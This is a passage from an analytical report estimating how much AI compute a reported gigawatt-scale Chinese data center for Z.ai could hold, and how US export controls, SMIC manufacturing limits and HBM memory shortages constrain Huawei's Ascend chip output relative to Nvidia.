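If the United States had never imposed the controls, Beijing would have had less reason to steer companies away from Nvidia, and Chinese labs would probably have kept buying its chips as they had before 2022. Huawei would have had a harder time finding customers. Judging the policy as a whole requires this comparison, but it is the more speculative of the two because it means guessing how the Chinese government, Nvidia and Huawei would have behaved over several years.

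Selling Nvidia's best chips to Chinese labs would also have left fewer for American labs, because Nvidia can make only a limited number. Any assessment of how the controls affected the US lead has to count this as well as the chips Chinese labs didn't get.

In November 2026 the United States restricted access to some advanced computing outside China, which may be a more direct test of US sanctions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, had been expected that month but might not appear until 2027. It added that the gap between releases at Moonshot, a rival Chinese lab, could grow from six months to 12 or more.

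These are forecasts, and AI models are often late for other reasons. But if GLM-5.5 is delayed because Z.ai has lost access to chips abroad, the sanctions still hinder its work four months after iXBT's headline. Such a delay would also suggest that the gigawatt site could not yet make up for the loss.

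## How much computing could a gigawatt of Chinese chips provide?

The data center could replace chips that Z.ai loses access to abroad only if it provides enough compute. Its power capacity gives a rough estimate of how much it could provide. A full gigawatt of IT power, filled with chips like Huawei's Ascend 910C, would give Z.ai roughly half a million H100e. That is less than half of what a gigawatt of current Nvidia systems provides, and about a third of the compute at the world's largest AI data center. The site almost certainly had far less in July, when only part of it was running.

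### Why power is a poor measure of compute

Data centers with the same power can differ severalfold in compute. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a data center in Hebei province with 169 megawatts of IT power, almost exactly as much as Huawei has running at Horinger. Epoch estimates 32,000 H100e at Zhangbei and 81,000 at Horinger. Zhangbei probably uses Nvidia's H20. Nvidia cut that chip's processing power to satisfy the US limits but did not cut its electricity use in proportion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that SpaceX's data center of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, started up in October 2025 with 239 megawatts and 278,000 H100e. That is about six times as much compute per megawatt as at Zhangbei.

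A large share of a site's electricity also never reaches an AI chip. Epoch AI has estimated where the power goes at peak load in a data center built around Nvidia's GB200 systems:

- Inside the servers, ordinary processors, links and storage add 53 percent to what the AI chips draw.
- Network switches and management machines add another 14 percent to the servers' total.
- Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40 percent to all of that.

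Together, these factors bring the site's total power to 2.44 times that of the chips alone, so a site drawing 1 gigawatt would deliver about 410 megawatts to its AI chips. The shares may differ at a Huawei site, since Epoch worked from Nvidia's designs.

Chinese chips also do less computing per unit of electricity than chips made with the newest manufacturing processes. Huawei can't have its chips made with those processes, so it connects more of them. Its main product of this kind is the CloudMatrix 384. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 384 Ascend chips and 192 ordinary processors joined by a very fast network, so that software can treat them as one machine. The links are all optical, and each system has 6,912 transceivers.

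Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares Huawei's CloudMatrix system with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell-generation chips. Huawei's system has about 1.7 times the processing power but draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's, so it uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. Tom's Hardware relied on the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose own article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives a slightly worse ratio of 2.5.

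The extra electricity is not a serious problem for a Chinese developer. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon and has plenty of power, the reverse of the West, and that since about 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid. Tom's Hardware cites electricity prices of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions. At that price, running a gigawatt at full load for a year costs about $490 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, so a year's electricity would be a little over 1 percent of that. (Epoch uses the same $38 billion for every site, whatever its chips, so its cost estimate for Horinger is no evidence that Huawei's hardware is cheaper per gigawatt than Nvidia's.)

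Securing a gigawatt is therefore less of an achievement in China than in the United States, where power is often the hardest thing for data center builders to get.

### What Epoch AI found at Horinger

Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger gives the most detailed public estimate of compute at a large Chinese site. They worked mostly from satellite images of the cooling equipment, which usually sits on the roof or next to the building.

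Epoch's researchers built a model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the floor space it takes up, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Product specifications suggest that the capacity estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of it. The model's accuracy depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of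 that size.

The Horinger campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling and estimated that together they have 286 megawatts of IT power capacity. Much of the campus is probably for AI, because Huawei's documents indicate that it has servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

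Three of the four buildings seem to be operating. One satellite image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others show coloured "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that the fans were turning. Cars were also parked outside one building. The fourth building was complete but not yet in use in September, and Epoch expects it to start up in December 2026.

Epoch AI's directory entry gives a much lower figure, 170 megawatts, for what is now running. The fourth building is idle, which explains part of the difference, and empty racks explain the rest. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. It expects 216 megawatts, or 76 percent of 286, once all four buildings are open. Z.ai's data center may also have about a quarter of its racks empty even when it is finished and running.

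Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their number and types from Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service about four months after they are sold. They arrived at a mixture of Ascend 910B and 910C chips in the first building and only 910Cs in the others, for a total of about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. They consider this plausible because 105,000 would be only 11 percent of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026.

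To convert the chips into H100e, they count each 910C as about 0.76 of an H100. Figures from Zuo and colleagues lead to the same value. They report that their system processed 6,688 input tokens (pieces of text) per second on each chip, or 4.45 for each trillion operations per second of rated performance. The chip's rating must then be about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion, and 1,500 ÷ 1,979 is about 0.76.

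The estimate for Horinger is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put this at about 7 percent of Colossus 2, which had 1,112,000 H100e when Epoch AI updated its entry in August. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, which reduces Horinger's share to about 5.5 percent.

The VNET campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 221 megawatts of IT power and 123,000 H100e, again from 910Cs. The chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The evidence that this site is running is weaker. Epoch saw when the buildings were complete and assumed the equipment would take three months to install, but it does not report seeing turning fans or water vapour.

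### From a gigawatt to H100-equivalents

Horinger's figures are enough to convert a gigawatt into chips and compute:

1. Power per chip: 170 megawatts ÷ 113,000 chips ≈ 1.5 kilowatts. This includes each chip's share of the servers and network.
2. Compute per megawatt: 81,000 H100e ÷ 170 megawatts ≈ 480 H100e.
3. Chips in a gigawatt: 1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 665,000.
4. Compute in a gigawatt: 1,000 megawatts × 480 H100e ≈ 480,000 H100e.

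The CloudMatrix specifications provide a check on the first step that doesn't depend on satellite images. Dividing 559 kilowatts by 384 chips also gives about 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

VNET's figures are slightly higher, at about 560 H100e per megawatt. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the campus would have about 162,000 chips drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, and a gigawatt would power about 730,000 chips, equivalent to 560,000 H100e. Epoch assumes nearly the same hardware at both sites, so the gap between 480,000 and 560,000 probably reflects uncertainty about how much power the chips need. Half a million H100e per gigawatt is a reasonable rounded estimate for both.

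If the reported gigawatt covers the whole site, the result is lower. Epoch assumes that total power is 1.4 times IT power, or 1.2 times for cloud giants such as Google or Amazon. Dividing by 1.4 leaves 714 megawatts for computing equipment, enough for about 475,000 to 520,000 chips, which would provide 340,000 to 400,000 H100e. Dividing by 1.2 would leave 833 megawatts, enough for 400,000 to 460,000 H100e.

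Current Nvidia systems provide about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power at each of three American sites in Epoch's data. The sites are Colossus 2, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 megawatts, 1,019,000 H100e), and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (636 megawatts, 769,000 H100e). Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300, which Cottier and Bye count as about 2.5 H100e each. At that rate, each of its chips draws about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment. That is about 40 percent more electricity than a 910C uses, for more than three times the rated performance.

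Measured this way, a gigawatt of Nvidia systems provides 2.1 to 2.5 times as much compute as a gigawatt of 910Cs, close to SemiAnalysis's ratio for the two systems. An American developer could match a gigawatt of Huawei chips with 400 to 470 megawatts of Nvidia systems.

American sites without Nvidia chips can have a smaller advantage. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic and uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, has 818,000 H100e on 1,037 megawatts, or about 790,000 per gigawatt. A gigawatt of 910Cs would have 60 to 70 percent as much rated compute as a gigawatt at New Carlisle.

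| What the site might contain | IT power (MW) | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt of IT power, full of 910Cs | 1,000 | 480,000–560,000 | 32–38% |
| 1 gigawatt of total site power, full of 910Cs | 714 | 340,000–400,000 | 23–27% |
| The same, with 76% of racks in use | 543 | 260,000–300,000 | 18–20% |
| A tenth of 1 gigawatt of IT power | 100 | 48,000–56,000 | 3–4% |
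| For comparison: 1 gigawatt of IT power, full of Nvidia B200s and B300s | 1,000 | about 1,200,000 | about 80% |

These figures for Z.ai's site are estimates, which assume that the unnamed chips are like the 910C and that the site needs about as much supporting equipment as Horinger or VNET.

VNET's planned campus is the closest real comparison for a Chinese site of this size. Epoch expects it to reach 700 megawatts and the equivalent of 388,000 H100s in late 2027, about three and a half years after builders began clearing the land. Even then, it would have about a quarter of the compute that Colossus 2 has now.

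### How sensitive is the estimate?

Newer Huawei chips would lower the estimate, at least on this measure. The Ascend 950 is Huawei's flagship for 2026, but it does less 8-bit arithmetic than the 910C. Its two processor dies are about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 in the 910C, according to a study of Huawei's chip plans by Epoch AI. Huawei probably made them smaller because it now depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and large dies are more likely to have defects. The 950DT, the version with more and faster memory, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100.

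The 950DT's electricity use has not fallen to match. Huawei lists a 100-kilowatt power supply for a cabinet of 64 chips, which allows up to about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, not counting equipment outside the cabinet. Epoch projects that a fifth AI building at Horinger, due in 2028, would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt could power about 560,000 950DTs, which would provide only about 270,000 H100e.

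If Z.ai's data center was still adding chips after July, it would probably receive many of the newer 950s, which Epoch expects to make up about 70 percent of Huawei's AI chip production in 2026.

The 950 is not really a step backwards from the 910C, because the two ratings use different kinds of numbers. Zuo and colleagues ran their model with 8-bit integers, while the 950's rating is for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which can cover a much wider range of values. Epoch believes most frontier training runs use the floating-point kind. A lab that had to train on 910Cs with 16-bit numbers instead would get about half the speed. Tom's Hardware gives the chip's 16-bit performance as 780 trillion operations per second, or 0.39 of an H100 working with 8-bit numbers. A gigawatt of 910Cs would then be worth about 260,000 H100e for training, almost the same as a gigawatt of 950DTs. The estimate of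 half a million may therefore be too high for developing models, which is the purpose Bloomberg's source described.

The Chinese site might compare better at serving models to users than its H100e total would indicate, because that work depends heavily on memory speed, which H100e don't measure. In the Tom's Hardware comparison, Huawei's system needs 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same arithmetic, 1.8 times for the same memory speed and 1.1 times for the same amount of memory. A gigawatt of 910Cs would therefore provide as much memory speed as a little over half a gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. The 950PR, the cheaper version of the new chip, would lose much of this benefit because its memory is half as fast as the 910C's.

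Epoch's confidence interval is also wide. Scaling its range for Horinger up to a gigawatt gives 210,000 to 830,000 H100e. That probably overstates the uncertainty, because some of it must be about how much power Horinger has, and here the power is fixed at a gigawatt. Even the top of the range is only about 70 percent of what a gigawatt of Nvidia systems provides, so the finding that Chinese chips provide less compute per gigawatt holds across the whole range.

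Nvidia's chips are also improving. The company claims that Rubin, its newest generation, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. Nvidia may have chosen a workload that favors Rubin, so multiplying 1.2 million H100e by 5.4 would be wrong. But a gigawatt of Rubin chips should still provide much more computing than a gigawatt at Colossus 2, and the 950DT doesn't give Huawei a comparable gain.

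Two other things could change the result by an unknown amount. Z.ai may use chips from Hygon, Moore Threads or other Chinese designers, whose performance per watt could be better or worse than Huawei's. All these figures are for rated performance, and how much of it Z.ai can use depends on its software and on how well thousands of chips work together.

### How much compute is in the clusters Z.ai is said to have?

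A cluster of 10,000 chips would consist of about 26 CloudMatrix systems, draw about 15 megawatts, and provide 7,600 H100e. Five such clusters would provide 38,000 H100e and use less than a tenth of a gigawatt. Colossus 2 had more than seven times that much compute when its first phase opened.

The 100,000 chips that Z.ai confirmed in August are more substantial. If they perform like 910Cs, they provide about 76,000 H100e, nearly as much as Horinger and about 5 percent of Colossus 2. That is a large installation by Chinese standards, wherever the chips are.

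DeepSeek's plans show the same gap between power and chips. It is building a gigawatt-scale data center in Inner Mongolia and intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By Epoch's figures for the 950DT, that many chips would need about 285 megawatts, less than a third of a gigawatt, and provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has now. DeepSeek plans to use them for inference and currently has no plans to train on them. When they arrive depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

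## Can China make enough chips to fill data centers of this size?

China can make enough AI chips to fill a few gigawatt sites a year, but a single company would struggle to get enough to fill its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, by far the country's largest producer, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that output would fill about 2.3 gigawatts of data centers. But hundreds of customers are competing for those chips, and about a third of the chips contain foreign memory that Huawei can no longer buy legally.

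### Processor dies

SMIC now makes most of Huawei's new processor dies. It can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to print fine circuits. Each extra exposure takes machine time, raises the cost and adds another chance of error.

This method also limits how many transistors fit on a die. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million per square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20 percent, and Chinese EUV machines to arrive after 2030.

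SMIC's production is also slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes eight months to make from the start of the wafer, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. At that pace, a wafer started when the Z.ai story was reported in July would become finished chips around March 2027.

Large dies make the problem worse. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so the share of dies that work (the yield) falls exponentially with their size:

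yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. The same calculation gives about 18 percent for the dies in the Ascend 910C and 35 percent for the smaller ones in the Ascend 950. More small dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many working dies per wafer for the 950 as for the 910C. Each 950 has a lower compute rating than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies would still provide about twice as much compute as a wafer of 910C dies. The 70 percent is an assumption, but the example explains why Huawei would choose a weaker chip for 2026.

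Even so, the supply of dies was probably not the main limit on Huawei's output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Its baseline forecast for Ascend needed at most 20,000 a month. Huawei is also building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

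Controls on equipment didn't prevent this expansion. Washington exempted Japanese and Dutch companies from its rules, and their governments often adopted similar controls months later or not at all. Chinese factories used these gaps to order years' worth of machines. The Dutch company ASML can still sell China a DUV model capable of 7-nanometre production. The EUV ban makes Huawei's dies weaker and more expensive, but SMIC can still make a lot of them.

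Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, was less relaxed about capacity. When a reporter asked him in September how Huawei divides advanced chips between phones and AI, he said China's advanced chipmaking capacity still can't meet fast-growing demand, according to 虎嗅's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Both views can be right, since SMIC may make enough dies for the available memory but still too few to meet customer demand.

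### Memory

Manufacturers make HBM by thinning DRAM dies, stacking them, and connecting the layers through tiny metal-filled holes in the silicon. Nvidia buys its HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The December 2024 controls cut Huawei off from legal supplies of these companies' HBM, and they limit Huawei's output more than any other control.

Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could build about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with the memory it was likely to have, but more than 5 million if HBM were not scarce. Five million would fill seven or eight one-gigawatt sites. They favour strict controls, and their estimate assumes that SMIC would assign far more of its capacity to Ascend. But Beijing also seems to see memory as the bottleneck. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, and did not ask for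 lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main hope for a domestic supply of HBM. In October 2025, DIGITIMES estimated that CXMT was three to four years behind SK Hynix and reported that it planned to mass-produce HBM3, an older generation, in 2026. Wccftech later reported a delay to the second half of the year in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November.

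The equipment controls slow CXMT down, but they have gaps here too. Epoch AI lists the machines that make and stack this kind of memory:

- For etching the holes, the US controls cover Lam Research's machines but not those of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese rival.
- Machines that fill the holes with metal are controlled.
- Thinning machines face only limited restrictions, and machines for cutting and bonding the dies face none.

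CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the US to add it to the Entity List. It was still not on the list in September 2025.

Huawei has responded by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions. Epoch thinks the 950PR uses memory that is slower and more plentiful than HBM, probably from CXMT. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Huawei designed this version for "prefill", the stage when a model reads the user's request, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data from memory. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to training and to writing answers.

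The 950DT has been slow to arrive. In October Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that large systems built from it were still in testing and that volume supply would start around the end of 2026 or early 2027, 虎嗅 reports. Huawei calls the memory its own design and plans to present a paper on a self-designed HBM in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The memory still has to be manufactured, and Downing notes that Huawei has not named a source.

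The shortage has also raised chip prices. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributed sharp increases to the cost of HBM. According to China Economic Review's summary of the report, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei's asking price for a 950DT card rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 when it estimated that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new asking price, the B300's advantage would be more than sixfold.

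### Packaging

In the last step, a packaging company places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine connections. The controls affect this step least. Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import most of the bonding machines. The January 2025 rule on foreign packaging firms has little effect if Huawei can have its chips packaged in China.

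Packaging still wastes scarce parts. Epoch AI assumes that one in five 910C packages fails, and each failure may waste two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. Failures will probably waste more in future chips, because Huawei plans to make up for SMIC's weaker process by putting more silicon in each package.

### How Chinese are the chips?

A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The "Chinese-made" chips at Z.ai's site could therefore include dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

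Huawei got the dies through shell companies that ordered them from TSMC. Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million, while officials told CSIS it was over 2 million. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for up to 1.45 million chips. Huawei got most of the memory through legal purchases before the controls took effect. Samsung sold China 11.4 million HBM stacks, 7 million of which arrived in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

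Epoch AI estimates how much of that memory was left at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received about 80 percent of the 13 million stacks. At 16 gigabytes each, that is 166 million gigabytes.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it built about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. With a fifth of packages failing, they used up about 122 million gigabytes.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, again allowing for failures.

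Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because memory smuggled into China in 2025 would have let Huawei save some of its stockpile. It estimates the amount of smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

Huawei will probably use up the stockpile in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of that year too. After that, Huawei will depend on SMIC's dies, Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle. So a site filled with 910Cs in 2025 is poor evidence that China could fill another in 2027.

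### What Huawei will make in 2026

In its study of Huawei, Epoch AI estimates chip production from the supply of each type of memory, because it considers memory the limiting part. It puts output at about 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
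| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column converts the units to H100 equivalents (H100e), counting each 950 as about 0.5 and each 910C as about 0.76. The total is 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. About two fifths of this compute depends on foreign HBM.

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips, and each is rated at about a seventh of an Nvidia chip, so its total compute is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The figure reaches only 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Colossus 2 alone has about 1.7 times as much compute installed as Huawei will produce all year.

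Later evidence suggests that 1.5 million may be slightly too high. Epoch's count includes 320,000 950DTs, but on Xu's timetable Huawei would have little of the year left to supply them in volume. Without them, Huawei would produce 1.18 million chips, with about 3 percent of the total compute of Nvidia's. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, and its customers have good reason to take chips as soon as they can.

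### How much of that would one gigawatt take?

A full gigawatt of IT power requires 665,000 to 730,000 910Cs, equal to almost half of the Ascends Huawei will make in 2026.

The supply of 910Cs is even tighter. Cottier and Bye's figures imply that Huawei had sold somewhat more than 900,000 of these chips by March 2026, so one full site would have used about three quarters of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts only 650,000, fewer than the site would need. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the chip had sold out there by late August.

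Huawei had shipped just over 1,000 of its large linked systems to more than 370 customers by September, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If each was a CloudMatrix with 384 chips, Z.ai would have needed more than 1,700 such systems for a full gigawatt, which is more than Huawei had shipped to all its customers. Huawei also sells chips in smaller servers, so these figures don't rule out a full site.

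Price is another obstacle. A 910C card cost more than 110,000 yuan in September, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026). At that price, 665,000 cards would cost about $11 billion, more than twice what Z.ai raised that month. China could much more easily supply the 100,000 domestic chips that Z.ai confirmed in August. Even if they were all Ascends, they would be about 7 percent of Huawei's output for the year.

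Newer chips don't solve the supply problem. A one-gigawatt data center would need about 560,000 950DTs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 in 2026. The 240,000 with Chinese HBM would be enough for about 430 megawatts. DeepSeek's planned cluster alone would take two thirds of those chips.

Huawei doesn't have chips to spare, even for markets it wants to enter. In June it was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) also named Malaysia and Egypt as possible markets. Within days Huawei had shelved its foreign plans because demand in China exceeded supply, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Xu said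 that the supply of Ascend chips still falls far short of domestic demand and urged Huawei's suppliers to produce more, faster.

He also said that Ascend's share of the Chinese market had probably overtaken Nvidia's, but he gave no figures, and the claim relies on Huawei's own data. The claim is plausible because Nvidia can sell so little in China, but a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese labs have enough chips.

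### Will Huawei catch up by 2030?

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses forecasts that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of this memory at first and 65 percent by 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. In the model, XMC supplies a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it to Huawei.

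In this scenario, Huawei makes about 0.5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1 percent in 2028. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei.

Memory accounts for most of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei in 2026, but by 2028 compute per gigabyte matters almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM (what remains after losses in stacking and packaging) and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028 CXMT's expansion reduces the difference in memory to 11 times, but Nvidia's newer chips get nine times as much compute per gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Even if China's memory industry did very well, Huawei would still be held back by its chips, largely because of SMIC's weaker processes.

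The 1 percent figure leaves out the 950PR, which uses slower memory instead of HBM. Adding that chip would raise the 2026 figure to a little over 2 percent. Epoch doesn't include it in later years because Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips of this kind, but Huawei could change those plans if HBM stays scarce.

The 2026 estimate is also sensitive to timing. Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches the forecast wafer rates only at the end of each year, and that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months. These two assumptions cut Huawei's estimated output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. The lack of volume production in late November suggests that Epoch was right to be cautious.

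Smuggling more HBM would help Huawei but would not close the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, which would cost more than $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch considers that much smuggling implausible.

Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory speed than on arithmetic. Measured by memory speed, which matters for serving models to users, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

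### Reasons to expect more

In September, Huawei sped up its plans and now expects to release the Ascend 960DT, its next training chip, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than before, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei had planned to double performance with each generation, a fourfold gain over two, but now aims for a sevenfold gain over two, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's study.

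Better chips help even when memory is scarce, because Huawei gets more compute from each stack of memory. But part of the gain comes from less precise number formats, which not every workload can use. If the target is for 4-bit arithmetic, seven times the 950's performance would only about match Nvidia's B300, which is already on sale. Somala and Bye had seen the faster plan and still expected Huawei to stay about four years behind through 2030.

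In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines, and the tools for bonding two layers are mostly free of export controls. Huawei will try it first on phone chips, which are small and run cool. The first Ascend chip with stacked dies is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser dies.

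Huawei is already good at linking large numbers of chips. Its next system will connect up to 8,192, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and it says its largest clusters can support a million. Linking chips makes weaker ones more useful, although distant chips communicate more slowly than neighbouring ones. It also worsens the shortage, since each system needs so many chips.

Other Chinese designers add to the total, but most of their chips are much weaker than Huawei's. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba has sold 470,000 chips, Baidu 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000. It counts nine companies besides Huawei, which together had supplied about 204,000 of the 904,000 H100e from all Chinese designers. Those 204,000 H100e are less than half of what a full gigawatt of 910Cs would provide.

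Some of these counts stop in mid-2025, and the companies are growing. Iluvatar, one of the smaller ones, doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips. According to a brokerage note cited by 华尔街见闻, Cambricon's new chip performs more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 70 percent of an H100's rate. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence survey in which 60 Chinese executives planned to raise the domestic share of their spending on AI chips from 30 to 46 percent within a year. But Cambricon's chip also needs HBM, so producing more of it could reduce production of the 950DT.

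Forecasts of CXMT's expansion vary. Notebookcheck reports that CXMT plans to triple its total output to 600,000 wafers a month, while Patel and colleagues expected 490,000 by 2030. Wccftech, citing the Korean outlet MK, reports that CXMT will assign about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, twice the rate Epoch AI assumes for the end of 2026. Even if this higher rate doubled the number of 950DTs with Chinese HBM that year, Huawei would gain only about 120,000 H100e, or half a percent of Nvidia's output.

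Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In autumn 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including those for about 600,000 910Cs, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Epoch's current estimate implies about 3 million, since each chip has two dies. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 if smuggling stopped. They had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. The 950PR, which doesn't use HBM, now makes up half of Huawei's expected output. Without the 950PR, Huawei would make about 750,000 chips, slightly fewer than in 2025. The forecast was roughly right about chips with HBM but underestimated how many Huawei would make without it.

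In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, up to 20 times its output in 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but a Chinese lab would have little trouble finding enough chips to fill a gigawatt data center.

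## Can frontier models be trained on Chinese chips alone?

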